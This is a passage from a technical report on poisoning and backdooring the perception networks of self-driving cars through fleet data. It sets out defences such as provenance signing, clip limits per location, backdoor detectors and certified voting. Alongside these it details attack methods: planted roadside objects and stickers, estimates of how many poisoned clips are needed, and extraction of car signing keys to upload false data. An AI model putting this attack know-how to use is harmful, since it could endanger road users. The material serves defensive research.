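Semi-supervised learning does not use a separate labeller. The network learns from a few labelled examples, predicts labels for a large unlabelled collection, and trains on those predictions once its confidence is high enough.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, presented the first attack on the unlabelled part of the training data alone. The attack aimed to make the network misclassify one chosen picture, so it was not a backdoor. The attacker inserted a series of pictures that changed gradually from a correctly labelled example of the desired class into the chosen picture. The network labelled the first picture in the series correctly, then gave the same label to the next, similar picture, and so on until it mislabelled the chosen one.

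The attack succeeded in 67% of trials across three datasets and three training methods when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and in 91% when 0.5% was. Older, less accurate training methods resisted it much better. Carlini suggests that more accurate methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, using more labelled pictures reduced the attack's success rate from five in eight to one in eight with one method, but made no difference with the most accurate method.

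The pictures in the chain were so alike that grouping similar pictures exposed them, which is another reason to remove near-duplicates. Carlini notes that an attacker could disguise the resemblance. In the basic attack, the pictures were digital blends of two photographs. An attacker who can change only the scene would have to arrange a series of real objects that range gradually from one kind of sign to another, and nobody seems to have tried this.

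Later attacks used unlabelled data to plant backdoors. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) report that several of these attacks had an average success rate of 84.7%, and that their defence cut it to 1.8%. The defence blurs the pictures, trains the network on which classes a picture does *not* belong to, and mixes pictures so that the trigger is no longer associated with a single class.

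According to this research, successful triggers form a repetitive pattern across the whole picture, while the cropping and distortion that are routine in this kind of training easily filter out small patches. This would make it harder for a roadside attacker to use a small patch such as a sticker on a sign. The research used ordinary image classification, so it is only indirect evidence about cars.

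Active learning and self-labelling can also be combined. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues examined Amazon's SageMaker service in 2020, it sent pictures that the network classified with low confidence to people for labelling. It labelled the high-confidence pictures with the network's own answers and trained on those too. A poisoned picture that the network confidently misread would then enter the training set without human inspection. The researchers pointed out this possibility but did not test it.

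### When the labelling model is fooled

So a roadside attacker's two goals, getting an object selected for training and getting it mislabelled, conflict. An object strange enough to make a network uncertain is likely to be selected, but it is also likely to be sent to a person, who will label it correctly. If an automatic labeller confidently misreads the object instead, it may never be sent to a person, but a developer selecting examples by uncertainty has no reason to choose it.

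Selection by disagreement could remove this conflict. Motional says that when its car and cloud systems disagree, it can use the cloud system's answer as training data because that system performs significantly better. If two oddly placed cones fooled the cloud system but not the car, the disagreement would mark the clip as valuable, the wrong answer would become its label, and retraining would teach the car's network a mistake it did not make before. This is an inference from Motional's 2021 description, which does not mention poisoning.

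Even without an attacker, disagreement concentrates the labeller's errors. Assume that the car's system is wrong about 2% of objects and the cloud system about 0.5%, that their errors are independent, and that they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The share of the disagreements in which the cloud system is the one at fault is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.98}{0.005 \times 0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.995} \approx 20\%$$

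A labeller that is right 99.5% of the time would therefore mislabel one in five of the selected objects. The error rates are invented, but the effect holds for any pair of fairly accurate systems. Training on these labels can still improve the network, since four in five correct one of its mistakes. However, a poisoned example would be mixed in with many innocent labelling errors.

A few wrong labels might be enough to poison the network. If an automatic labeller drew the lane wrongly in 30% of the 360 planted clips and reviewers caught four out of five of those errors, about 22 mislabelled clips would remain. The attack on lane detectors needed only 20 altered images, though in a far smaller dataset. The errors would also have to be in the same direction, because the network wouldn't learn a consistent error if the labelled lane bent left in half of the clips and right in the other half.

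Automatic labels are hard to check. Abbaspour and colleagues note that people review them slowly because the errors are unpredictable, so their pipeline uses further models to find mistakes. But a checking model built from the same pretrained network as the labelling model could miss the labelling model's errors. A reviewer who looked at a random 5% of all clips would have about a 68% chance of seeing at least one of the 22 bad ones. A reviewer who did see one would probably correct it as an ordinary labelling mistake.

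In *DriveFoundry*, experts' corrections improve the annotation system as well as the driving data, so catching one mistake could prevent many later ones. But an uncaught mistake might spread if the annotation system also learns from its own accepted labels. Developers could reduce this risk with little effort by sending a person the clips where the car and the annotation system disagree about a sign or a lane, especially when several come from the same place.

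## What can provenance checks prove about fleet data?

Provenance checks can prove that nobody has changed a recording since a car signed it. They also give good evidence of which car signed it, unless someone has taken control of the car's computer or extracted its key. They can't prove that nobody manipulated the scene in front of the camera, so a scene-only attacker passes all of them. Provenance records still help against a planted object, because developers can use them to limit how much one place contributes and to find related recordings once somebody notices a problem.

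### How a car could sign a recording

Car makers don't seem to have published their own schemes, but it's fairly obvious how to build one from standard cryptographic parts. During manufacture, the maker stores a secret key in the camera or the car's computer and records the matching public key in a register beside the car's identity. The secret key produces signatures, which the public key can only check.

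When the car records a clip $m$, it computes a hash $H(m)$, a fingerprint that is often 256 bits long. Unlike the perceptual hashes that find near-duplicates, this kind changes completely if a single pixel changes, and there is no known practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The car joins the hash to the metadata $d$, such as the time, the location and a running counter, and signs both with its secret key $sk$:

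$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(m)\,\|\,d\big)$$

The car then uploads the clip over an encrypted connection, and the server checks the signature against the register. The counter stops anyone from resubmitting an old, genuine clip as a new one.

After that, the developer has good reasons to change the file. It blurs faces, compresses the video and crops it, and each change breaks the match with the car's signature. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American agency wrote with partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. A copy that the developer permanently resizes, crops or flips should become a new entry with the change documented. A log can chain these entries together. If $e_k$ is the $k$-th entry, then

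$$h_k = H\big(h_{k-1}\,\|\,e_k\big)$$

Changing the third entry would change $h_3$ and every value after it. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so someone else needs to hold a signed copy of a recent value.

A developer wants to know that a file is unaltered, that a genuine car recorded it, and that nobody manipulated the scene. In each case below, one of these claims is false.

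| What happened | False claim | Does the signature check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file on a server | The file is unaltered | Yes |
| An owner made the car's computer sign false images | A genuine car recorded this scene | No |
| An honest car filmed a planted billboard | The scene was free of manipulation | No |

### A file altered on a server

Signatures work well for detecting edits to stored images. If an intruder pasted traffic cones into road images, as in the lane-detection attacks, the hashes would no longer match and the developer could discard the files. Even a subtle edit changes the hash, so the check also catches images edited to show a different road when the training software shrinks them.

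Labels need their own signatures because they don't exist when the car signs the clip. Someone could redraw a lane boundary without changing the clip or invalidating its signature. If each annotator signs their labels, an outsider can no longer swap them unnoticed. A dishonest annotator could still sign a false label, but if the developer discovered it, they could use the signature to find everything else that annotator had labelled.

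Signatures on individual clips also don't show whether other clips have been deleted. An attacker could strengthen a false association by removing the clips that contradict it, and every remaining signature would still be valid. A signed list of the dataset's full contents would reveal the missing clips.

The checks also have to happen at the right time. NSA recommends verifying the data store's certificate whenever a training run opens it, and aborting the run and doing a full audit if the check fails. Checking every file's hash as well would be practical. If each machine hashes one gigabyte a second, 100 machines could check Tesla's 2021 collection of 1.5 petabytes in about four hours.

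Provenance checks do not remove poisoned examples from a dataset. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, suggests in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers first remove those examples and then protect the cleaned data with provenance and integrity records. If developers add the records before cleaning, they protect the poisoned examples too.

### When the owner is the attacker

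A signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed the file. That key is stored in the car, which the owner can physically access. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to threats against car electronics, says the owner has unlimited time with the vehicle and can buy spare units. A thief or a rogue mechanic might have only minutes or hours, and could rarely remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed.

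Researchers have broken into production driving computers. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) extracted decryption keys and bypassed the entire boot security, the checks that should let the computer start only the maker's software, of an Nvidia chip used in Tesla's Autopilot. In a December 2023 Chaos Computer Club talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, researchers described gaining full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer. They extracted user data and the key, unique to that computer, that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

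Earlier that year, a team from the Technical University of Berlin with physical access to a Model 3 had extracted the key that authenticates the car to Tesla's network, according to Just Auto's *German students hack into a Tesla Model 3*. Hackster's *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* reported that this earlier attack could let someone clone a vehicle's internal identity.

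The published accounts of these attacks don't describe anyone uploading false training images, and Tesla's servers may run further checks that would reject them. Newer computers may also be harder to break into. Even so, the results show that a car's signature doesn't prove its camera recorded the scene. A safety certificate for the hardware doesn't provide that proof either. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes that processors certified to the highest automotive safety level, which are built to catch accidental faults, have proved vulnerable to deliberate ones.

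An owner who controls the car's computer is a much stronger attacker than someone with a sticker, because they can bypass the collection classifier and upload whatever they like, including the computed pixel changes that planted backdoors in Dao and colleagues' experiments. But the developer still chooses what to keep and how to label it, and false video has to be consistent across all the car's cameras.

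If every car has a different key, one compromised car can't sign for the others. If a developer accepts at most five clips per car for each training round, an attacker would need 72 identities to supply 360 clips in one round. Scrapped cars might provide some of them, so the developer should cancel the keys of written-off vehicles. It should also look for cloned identities, such as a car that appears in both Hamburg and Munich within ten minutes.

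An owner could put a screen in front of the camera without tampering with the car's electronics. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks on deployed networks in which electronic displays show fake pedestrians or speed limits. A car that filmed such a display would sign the recording correctly, even if the signing key were locked inside the camera. Comparing the camera's images with LiDAR or radar data is more likely to expose the screen than checking signatures.

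### A real billboard filmed by an honest car

Even if the car in Bait and Switch had signed every frame, the network would still have learned to follow the animals on the billboards. The time, location and labels would have been correct, and the file would have been intact. NSA quotes a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. The credentials give context for judging authenticity, but on their own they don't show whether the content is "true".

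Attackers have already poisoned other systems by submitting data through normal channels. NIST describes campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal malware service, which then misclassified the family. Both attacks relied on the systems continuing to learn from new submissions. Proof that the emails had arrived unaltered would not have protected the spam filter, because the attackers wrote the emails themselves.

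### What location and vehicle records add

The limit of ten clips per location suggested earlier works only if the recorded locations are accurate. Uncompromised cars normally record them correctly, but a compromised car could record a different false location for each clip, so the developer also needs a limit per vehicle. The per-vehicle limit does little against a billboard, since hundreds of cars may pass it.

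With both limits, an attacker who has planted objects at $J$ junctions and controls $m$ cars can supply at most

$$J\,c_p + m\,c_v$$

clips, where $c_p$ is the limit per place and $c_v$ the limit per vehicle. Three junctions and four compromised cars, with limits of ten and five, give 50 clips.

For data scraped from the web, NSA suggests a form of consensus, in which a developer trusts a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The equivalent for fleet data is to count the places where a pattern appears rather than the cars that recorded it, since a hundred cars may agree only because they all passed the same billboard. If a picture of a dog is linked to a green light at only three junctions, the developer has a reason to distrust the link, provided that somebody has thought to look for it.

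Reliable times and locations also let the developer compare a scene with earlier visits. If last month's clip of a junction shows no billboard and this month's does, the billboard is new. But streets change often. If a fleet revisited 100,000 junctions in a month and 5% had visibly changed, the comparison would flag 5,000 junctions, even if only three objects had been planted. The comparison is more useful when combined with other evidence, such as the same unfamiliar object appearing at several junctions within a few weeks.

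Another option is to force an attacker to keep control of the data for longer, as the NSA recommends. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so without such a measure, someone could insert false material just before a copy is made and have it preserved before an editor removes it. A car maker could accept a new roadside object only if it was still there a month later. This would raise the cost of an attack that uses a rented billboard, but leaving a sticker on a sign would cost nothing extra. It would also discard recordings of short-lived roadworks, which are among the scenes developers most want.

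These uses conflict with privacy. A developer that deletes locations entirely can't apply any of these place-based checks. It could compromise by keeping a rough map square and a pseudonym for each car. That would be enough to enforce limits, though perhaps not to send someone to inspect the right signpost.

### Tracing a bad example and retraining without it

Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack detected in a deployed network back to the training examples that caused it. For example, if an updated car misread a stickered stop sign, engineers might trace the error to one clip of a speed-limit sign with the same sticker. The clip's record would show where and when it was filmed. If the 360 poisoned clips came equally from three junctions, a search by location would find the other 119 from the same junction. To find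 the remaining 240, the engineers would have to search the images for the sticker. If a compromised car had supplied the clip, they would search by vehicle instead.

Deleting the clips isn't enough, because the developer may have made cropped copies or used an image generator to create new scenes from them. Xu and colleagues describe developers using generative models to replay failures and produce more examples of rare events, and a developer might do the same with an odd roadside object. An automatic labeller may also have trained on the clips. The log therefore has to connect each original clip to everything derived from it, including other networks trained on it.

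Let $D$ be the full dataset and $P$ the traced clips with all their descendants. The developer then trains a new network on

$$D \setminus P$$

that is, on everything except $P$. The starting point matters. If the clips entered with version 5 and the fleet now runs version 8, training onwards from version 8 begins with weights that the poison has already influenced. The cleaner remedy is to return to version 4 and repeat all four later rounds without $P$. The version trees that Xu and colleagues recommend would show where to restart. The engineers can then show the new network the stickered stop sign. If it still makes the same mistake, they probably missed some of the poison, or the sticker was never the cause.

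This could be slow and expensive. Until the new network is ready, the developer has to either leave the suspect version in the cars or reinstall an old one, which would undo every improvement since version 4.

Deletion requests can also leave gaps in the evidence. NSA prefers append-only storage but accepts that a developer may need to delete older data. If the developer deletes a video but keeps its hash and log entry, it can still establish which model versions it trained on that video, but nobody can inspect the video to see what was wrong with it.

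### What official guidance asks for

The most specific document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It sets out a dataset lifecycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, accompanied by safety analysis. It also covers collecting data in the field and retraining, revalidating and reapproving a network. As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, the dataset properties it lists include integrity and traceability, so developers have a reason to keep many of the records described above.

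Its published scope, however, covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO doesn't mention deliberate attacks in the scope or the introduction, partly because vehicle cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. But a planted billboard doesn't fit neatly under either, because nothing in the car malfunctions and nobody breaks into a computer. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so a new edition could address this.

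The worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how a poisoned dataset could pass such checks. One of their requirements is at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, but a fully annotated set of 11,000 would pass even if 360 of the images showed a planted object. Under their approach, engineers also list failures they know from experience, such as shadows mistaken for obstacles, and test for those. A developer could improve the testing by adding planted objects to that list.

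NIST discusses physical objects mostly as ways of fooling a trained network. Its examples include stickers on road signs, and sunglasses and earrings used as backdoor triggers. It lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data, test data and source code. The list does not separately include arranging a scene for someone else's camera, although that could count as a weak form of control over training data.

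The closest case in NIST's taxonomy involves software that detects attacks on industrial equipment. This software often retrains on readings collected during operation, so an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during training to hide a real attack later. Models trained on customer fleet data are also retrained on data collected during operation, but the industrial attack uses false signals rather than a staged physical scene. NIST recommends provenance records among its defences but offers no specific check for staged surroundings.

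The NSA gives the most detailed advice on signatures and logs but none on physical scenes. One of its rules of thumb could mislead a car maker. It suggests that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from natural drift in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attacker. But a backdoor needn't change measured performance at all, and clips of a planted object would arrive gradually over weeks.

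There is little public evidence of what developers check. Tesla's Autopilot key shows that by 2023 its driving computers identified themselves to the company's servers. This protects the connection but does not by itself protect stored clips, and Tesla does not appear to have disclosed whether its cars sign individual recordings. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a pipeline that automatically checks labels and data coverage, but they don't mention signed uploads. They credit the public datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open with explicitly addressing integrity and traceability, but the creators of those datasets ran the recording vehicles themselves, so they did not have to decide whether to trust data from customers' cars.

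## Can poisoned data or a backdoored network be detected before release?

A developer can sometimes detect poisoned data or a backdoored network before release, but nobody has shown that any method works on a driving network poisoned from the roadside. Some methods search the training data for examples that differ from the rest, and others search the finished network for a trigger. Certified defences instead offer a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee most relevant to a planted object holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples, so it helps only if the developer counts all recordings of that object as one example.

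### Searching the training data for a separate group

Pictures that a network processes similarly produce similar lists of numbers in its later layers. In activation clustering, the developer collects these lists for all pictures with the same label and splits them into two groups. If one group of "speed limit" pictures is small and distinct, it might consist of stop signs with stickers and false labels, because the network classifies those by the sticker and real speed-limit signs by the printed speed.

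The spectral-signature method gives each picture a score instead. If $h_i$ is the list for picture $i$, $\mu$ the average list for that label and $v$ the direction in which the lists vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains again. This works only if the poisons cause much of the variation. Suppose they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the label's pictures and lie at a distance $\Delta$ from the others, while ordinary differences such as weather produce a variance of $\sigma^2$. The poisons add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, so they dominate roughly when

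$$\Delta > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

The distance has to be about 4.6 times $\sigma$ if 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and about 17 times $\sigma$ for 360 planted clips among 100,000 pictures of speed-limit signs.

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider such filters effective against many attacks that use false labels or visible patches. Poisoned roadside clips with correct labels are harder to detect, because a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is still a speed-limit sign, and its images may not form a separate group. Images of snow-covered signs may well form one, so a separate group doesn't prove poisoning. But a developer could look at a few pictures from each group and check where the cars recorded them.

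Filters can also miss most of the poison. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tested a filter that removes pictures whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. The attacks altered 500 correctly labelled pictures to make a network misclassify one chosen picture. Against one attack, the filter removed 431 poisoned pictures and 63 clean ones, yet the attack still succeeded in 25% of trials. Against another, it removed only 31 poisoned pictures and 464 clean ones.

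### Searching the finished network for a trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that makes the network give the same wrong answer to almost any picture. Neural Cleanse, an early method, finds the smallest such pattern for each class. If changing 20 pixels is enough to make the network label any sign "speed limit", while every other class requires changing several hundred, the network probably has a backdoor.

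*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a backdoor's trigger without access to the network's weights. The developer needs a few clean pictures and a list of general trigger types, such as patches, colour filters and warping. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, since even a patch of three by three pixels in eight colours has about 120 billion versions if it can go in 900 places. DeBackdoor instead starts with a random trigger, makes small changes to its colours, shape or position, and keeps those that make it more effective. Early on it also keeps some changes that make the trigger less effective, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a weak trigger that no small change would improve.

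A plain success rate would do little to guide the search for a trigger, because a slightly better trigger rarely changes the network's answer on any of the few test pictures. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a continuous version of the rate that reflects small improvements. They report almost perfect detection across the attacks, networks and datasets they tried.

The method relies on backdoors having a high success rate, typically above 95%. Real traffic cones triggered one of the lane backdoors described earlier only 57% of the time. That rate is still dangerous on a road, but a search for near-certain triggers could miss the backdoor. The developer also has to include the right type of trigger in the search, and two oddly placed cones beside a lane are not an obvious choice.

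Popovic and colleagues considered a developer who receives a finished network from an outside supplier. A car maker that trains its own network has both the weights and the training data, so it can combine several kinds of search. If a certain sticker reliably makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, the network needs fixing even if the weakness arose by accident, so the car maker doesn't have to prove that anyone planted the trigger.

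### Why object detectors are harder to check

A sign classifier gives one answer per picture, but an object detector may draw 30 boxes in one street scene. A backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object, miss it or detect one that isn't there. *ODPure* (2026) cites this variety as one reason defences for classifiers do not carry over easily to detectors. The defence it proposes cleans images as they reach the detector, so it protects a network in use but does not check it before release.

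Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, present a check called DistScan that needs no trigger. Detectors first propose many overlapping boxes, each with a guessed class, and then discard the duplicates. DistScan counts the classes among these early guesses on clean images. It then compares their shares $Q_c$ with the shares $R_c$ in the training labels. With $M_c$ as the average of the two, the difference is

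$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \ln\frac{R_c}{M_c}$$

$D$ is zero if the shares match. If cars, pedestrians and signs make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the labels but 70%, 20% and 10% of the guesses, $D$ is about 0.007. DistScan flags a network when $D$ exceeds a threshold.

DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99% across 288 object detectors, 72 of which were clean. ODSCAN, a trigger-reconstruction method, scored 50% because it classed every network as clean. It searches for a small, solid-coloured patch that makes the network mistake one class for another, but the backdoors in this test disrupted whole scenes.

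Two choices in this comparison helped DistScan's score. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to maximize accuracy on the same networks they were scoring, although they did this for the rival methods too. They also kept only backdoors that almost completely destroyed object detection when triggered. In a further test on 360 networks, with other attacks and other network designs, DistScan would have ranked a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 87% of the time, compared with 58% for ODSCAN and 50% for guessing.

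All these detectors worked on everyday photographs, against attackers who controlled the whole training process. A roadside attack with correct labels might leave much less for DistScan to detect, because the planted speed-limit signs would add to their class's share of the training data as well as influence the network's guesses. A few hundred clips would also barely change either.

### How the published driving backdoors fared

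Two of the groups that built lane-detection backdoors also tested defences against them. Han and colleagues ruled out two well-known defences, including Neural Cleanse, because they require a network that outputs classes, and a lane detector outputs lines. The table gives the main results for the defences that the two groups tested, except further training on clean data.

| Attack | Defence | Result |
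|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Remove rarely active neurons, then retrain | The backdoor survived until accuracy on all images collapsed |
| Han and colleagues | Filter images altered to change when shrunk | The cones remained |
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Three detectors of artificial images | Each flagged under 3% of poisoned images |
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Remove 50 of 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer | Attack success fell from 74.19% to 73.67% |
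| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Remove 400 of those neurons | Attack success fell to 15.87%, but accuracy fell from 74.20% to 21.19% |
| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Ask a vision-language model to find anomalies | It flagged 6% of images with cones and 3% of those with mud |

Detectors of artificial images don't help against a scene-only attacker, because the cones are real. The vision-language result is more worrying, because a cone on a road also looks normal to a person. Neither group reported trying activation clustering or spectral signatures, although a developer with the training data could adapt both methods to lane detection.

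Tests of defences on LiDAR detectors are hard to find. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes a LiDAR attack that is closer to one that could be carried out from the roadside than those covered earlier, but it discusses defences without testing any. The attacker would put an object on cars that data-collection vehicles will pass. The labels would remain correct, and the detector would learn to associate the object with cars. It should then mistake a pedestrian carrying the object for a car.

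They have not built such an object. They inserted its points by computer into 16 of 3,260 training scans and trained an existing detector further on the result. When they added the same clump of points to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector reported 73% of them as cars and missed another 26%. With a random clump of the same size, used for both poisoning and testing, the figures were 42% and 58%. The careful design mainly made the detector report more people as cars. The detector failed to recognize almost everyone with either clump, so much of the disruption may come from covering a person in extra points rather than from the backdoor.

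Parsons and Li expect the usual searches of training data to fail because the labels are correct and the object is a tiny part of a busy scan. They also point out that nobody has settled which numbers to cluster when a detector outputs a varying number of boxes. A search for unusually strong echoes would flag ordinary reflective road signs. Deleting suspicious points before detection could erase distant pedestrians, who return few points. These arguments are sensible, but an experiment might contradict them.

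Reports that defences failed deserve scepticism when they come from the people who designed the attack, because they choose which defences to try and have little reason to tune them until they work. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on attacks against object detectors, covers further training and input cleaning but leaves out pruning and detection during use. It also excludes repair by training on deliberately difficult images, because adapting this method to object detectors is complicated. Four months later, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) presented a version made for them.

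Stopping a published attack is not strong evidence that a defence works either, since the next attacker can design around it. Defence papers also tend to choose comparisons that favour their own method. DistScan, for example, was compared with a rival built for a different kind of backdoor. More convincing evidence would come from independent tests in which the attackers know the defence and the defenders have tuned it for driving data.

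### A guarantee from a majority vote

A certified defence's guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines this limit as a number of poisoned examples. It uses a fixed rule to sort the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one network on each part and combines the networks' predictions by vote. The rule depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example affects only one network and changes at most one vote.

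Suppose the winning answer has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$. The worst a poisoned example can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After $r$ poisoned examples, the winner is still ahead if

$$n_A-r > n_B+r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r < \frac{n_A-n_B}{2}$$

Suppose 50 networks classify a stickered stop sign, and 38 vote "stop", nine vote "speed limit" and three vote for something else. "Stop" leads "speed limit" by 29 votes, so the result withstands 14 poisoned examples. In the worst case, each of the 14 switches one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which leaves "stop" ahead by 24 to 23, and a fifteenth could reverse the result.

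It doesn't matter whether the poison is a billboard, a false label or a computed pattern. But altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the rule may send the altered version to a different part. So the same vote withstands only seven alterations.

The guarantee also covers only changes caused by poisoning. If the sticker would fool most of the networks even after clean training, the vote will be wrong.

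### What voting costs

Splitting the training data among networks that vote lowers accuracy, because each network learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tried the method on 39,209 German traffic-sign pictures. With 50 networks, the vote was right for 89.2% of test signs, while the individual networks averaged 73.9%. For half of the test signs, the vote would provably stay correct if up to 20 training pictures were added or deleted. With 100 networks, each had only about 392 pictures from which to learn 43 kinds of sign. The vote's accuracy fell to 55.9%, and the guarantee for half of the test signs fell to four changes.

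Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the drawbacks of these defenses on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. They made each network narrower as the number of networks grew to save computation.

| Networks | Most added poisons a unanimous vote can withstand | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
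|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.53% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 35.92% | 3.7 hours | 28.9 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 25.96% | 3.0 hours | 47.2 seconds |
| 16 | 8, if a tie keeps the original answer | 18.29% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 seconds |

Guaranteeing protection against a single poisoned picture reduced accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Training took less computation, but classification with 16 networks took eight times as long, which is a problem for a car that has to react within milliseconds. Larger batches of pictures reduced this to about six times, but a car can't wait to collect a batch. Accuracy should fall less on easier tasks. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top 100, accuracy with 16 networks fell by only 14 points. A traffic light has just a few possible colours, so the loss of accuracy from having networks vote on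 it might be acceptable.

They also tested backdoors that exceeded the guaranteed limit. They put a black square on random training pictures and falsely labelled them all as one class. With 64 of these pictures, the attack success rate was 85% against a single network and 57% against 16 voting networks. With 384, the rates were 98% and 97%, so voting made almost no difference.

Those 384 pictures were 0.03% of the training data, slightly less than the 0.036% share of the 360 planted clips in the earlier roadside estimate. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor with a very small share of the data, even in a dataset of more than a million pictures, if the labels are false and the trigger is large. The trigger here was a square that covered a sixteenth of each picture. When Wang and Feizi shrank it to one pixel, 384 pictures had almost no effect on a single network.

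The experiment also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters, not only their share. Splitting the data among 16 networks leaves the poisoned share in each part about the same but divides the number by 16. When there were only 64 poisoned pictures, this weakened the attack considerably. However, the networks were also smaller and voted on the answer, which may explain some of the difference.

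More elaborate voting schemes improve the guarantee somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several networks, so their training sets overlap. Further changes to the voting scheme may add little, though. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient training method is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection. Larger gains would then require networks that learn the task from fewer examples.

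### A guarantee against small pixel changes

Hong and colleagues limit the size of the changes to the training pictures rather than the number of changes. They add random noise to every training picture, then remove it with a diffusion model, the same type of image generator that added mud to the lane images. Faint tampering tends to disappear along with the noise. The developer then trains on the cleaned pictures without needing to know which ones were poisoned.

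To obtain the guarantee, the developer repeats this with fresh noise and trains many networks. If a share $p$ of them gives the same answer and the noise has strength $\sigma$, the answer withstands changes up to a distance of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and $p$ is a cautious estimate that allows for chance. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.32. It applies to all the changes across the training set taken together. Turning one pixel from black to white changes it by at least 1 on the usual scales, so a visible billboard is far outside the guarantee. The diffusion model would probably also treat a real billboard as part of the street and leave it in the picture.

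Hong and colleagues report in summary that attack success fell to 2–16% for developers who train from scratch. Their detailed figures for the setting they recommend differ slightly. The success rate fell from 34–71% to 3–10% for an attack on a single chosen picture and from 19–41% to 7–20% for a backdoor attack. Accuracy dropped from about 90–92% to 72–75%. Less noise preserved more accuracy but raised the success rate of one version of the backdoor attack from 40.5% to 66.5%.

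Results were much better when the developer adapted a pretrained network. Light noise cut the strongest attack's success rate from 100% to at most 4%, and accuracy hardly changed. But the guarantee doesn't cover backdoors, even when the poison is faint, because the attacker also adds a trigger to the image given to the finished network. The lower success rates for backdoors have been shown only in experiments.

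The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 networks at 15 seconds each, which was possible only because the images were tiny. For a large perception network, it is far more practical to give up the guarantee, clean the data and train once.

### Counting one junction as one example

The voting guarantee holds for any visible object the attacker uses, but an ordinary sorting rule would make it useless against a roadside attack. Sorting clips individually would spread 360 clips of the same three junctions across all 50 networks, about seven in each, so the attacker could influence every vote.

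A developer could instead sort clips by location, so that every clip of a junction goes to the same network. Three junctions could then affect at most three networks, however many cars drove past, and any answer with a lead of at least seven votes would be safe. The example vote of 38 to nine would withstand planted objects at 14 junctions. A clip altered by a sticker would also stay in the same part as the original, so an alteration would no longer count as two changes. These guarantees follow from the same derivation, but nobody seems to have tried sorting by location on driving data.

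Wang and Feizi mention a related method that sorts data by when it was collected, which protects against attackers who start too late or don't continue long enough. Like the waiting period for new roadside objects, it would hinder an attack that uses a rented billboard more than one that uses a sticker left up for a year.

A fleet data loop could break the guarantee in several ways. A compromised car that reports false locations could plant clips in every network's training data. If all 50 networks start from one that has already trained on the planted clips, or share an automatic labeller that learned from them, a single junction can affect them all. A less obvious problem arises when a developer labels a fixed number of clips, because the planted ones may push out clips from other places and so change the training data of other networks. Labelling a fixed number from each group of locations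 would avoid this.

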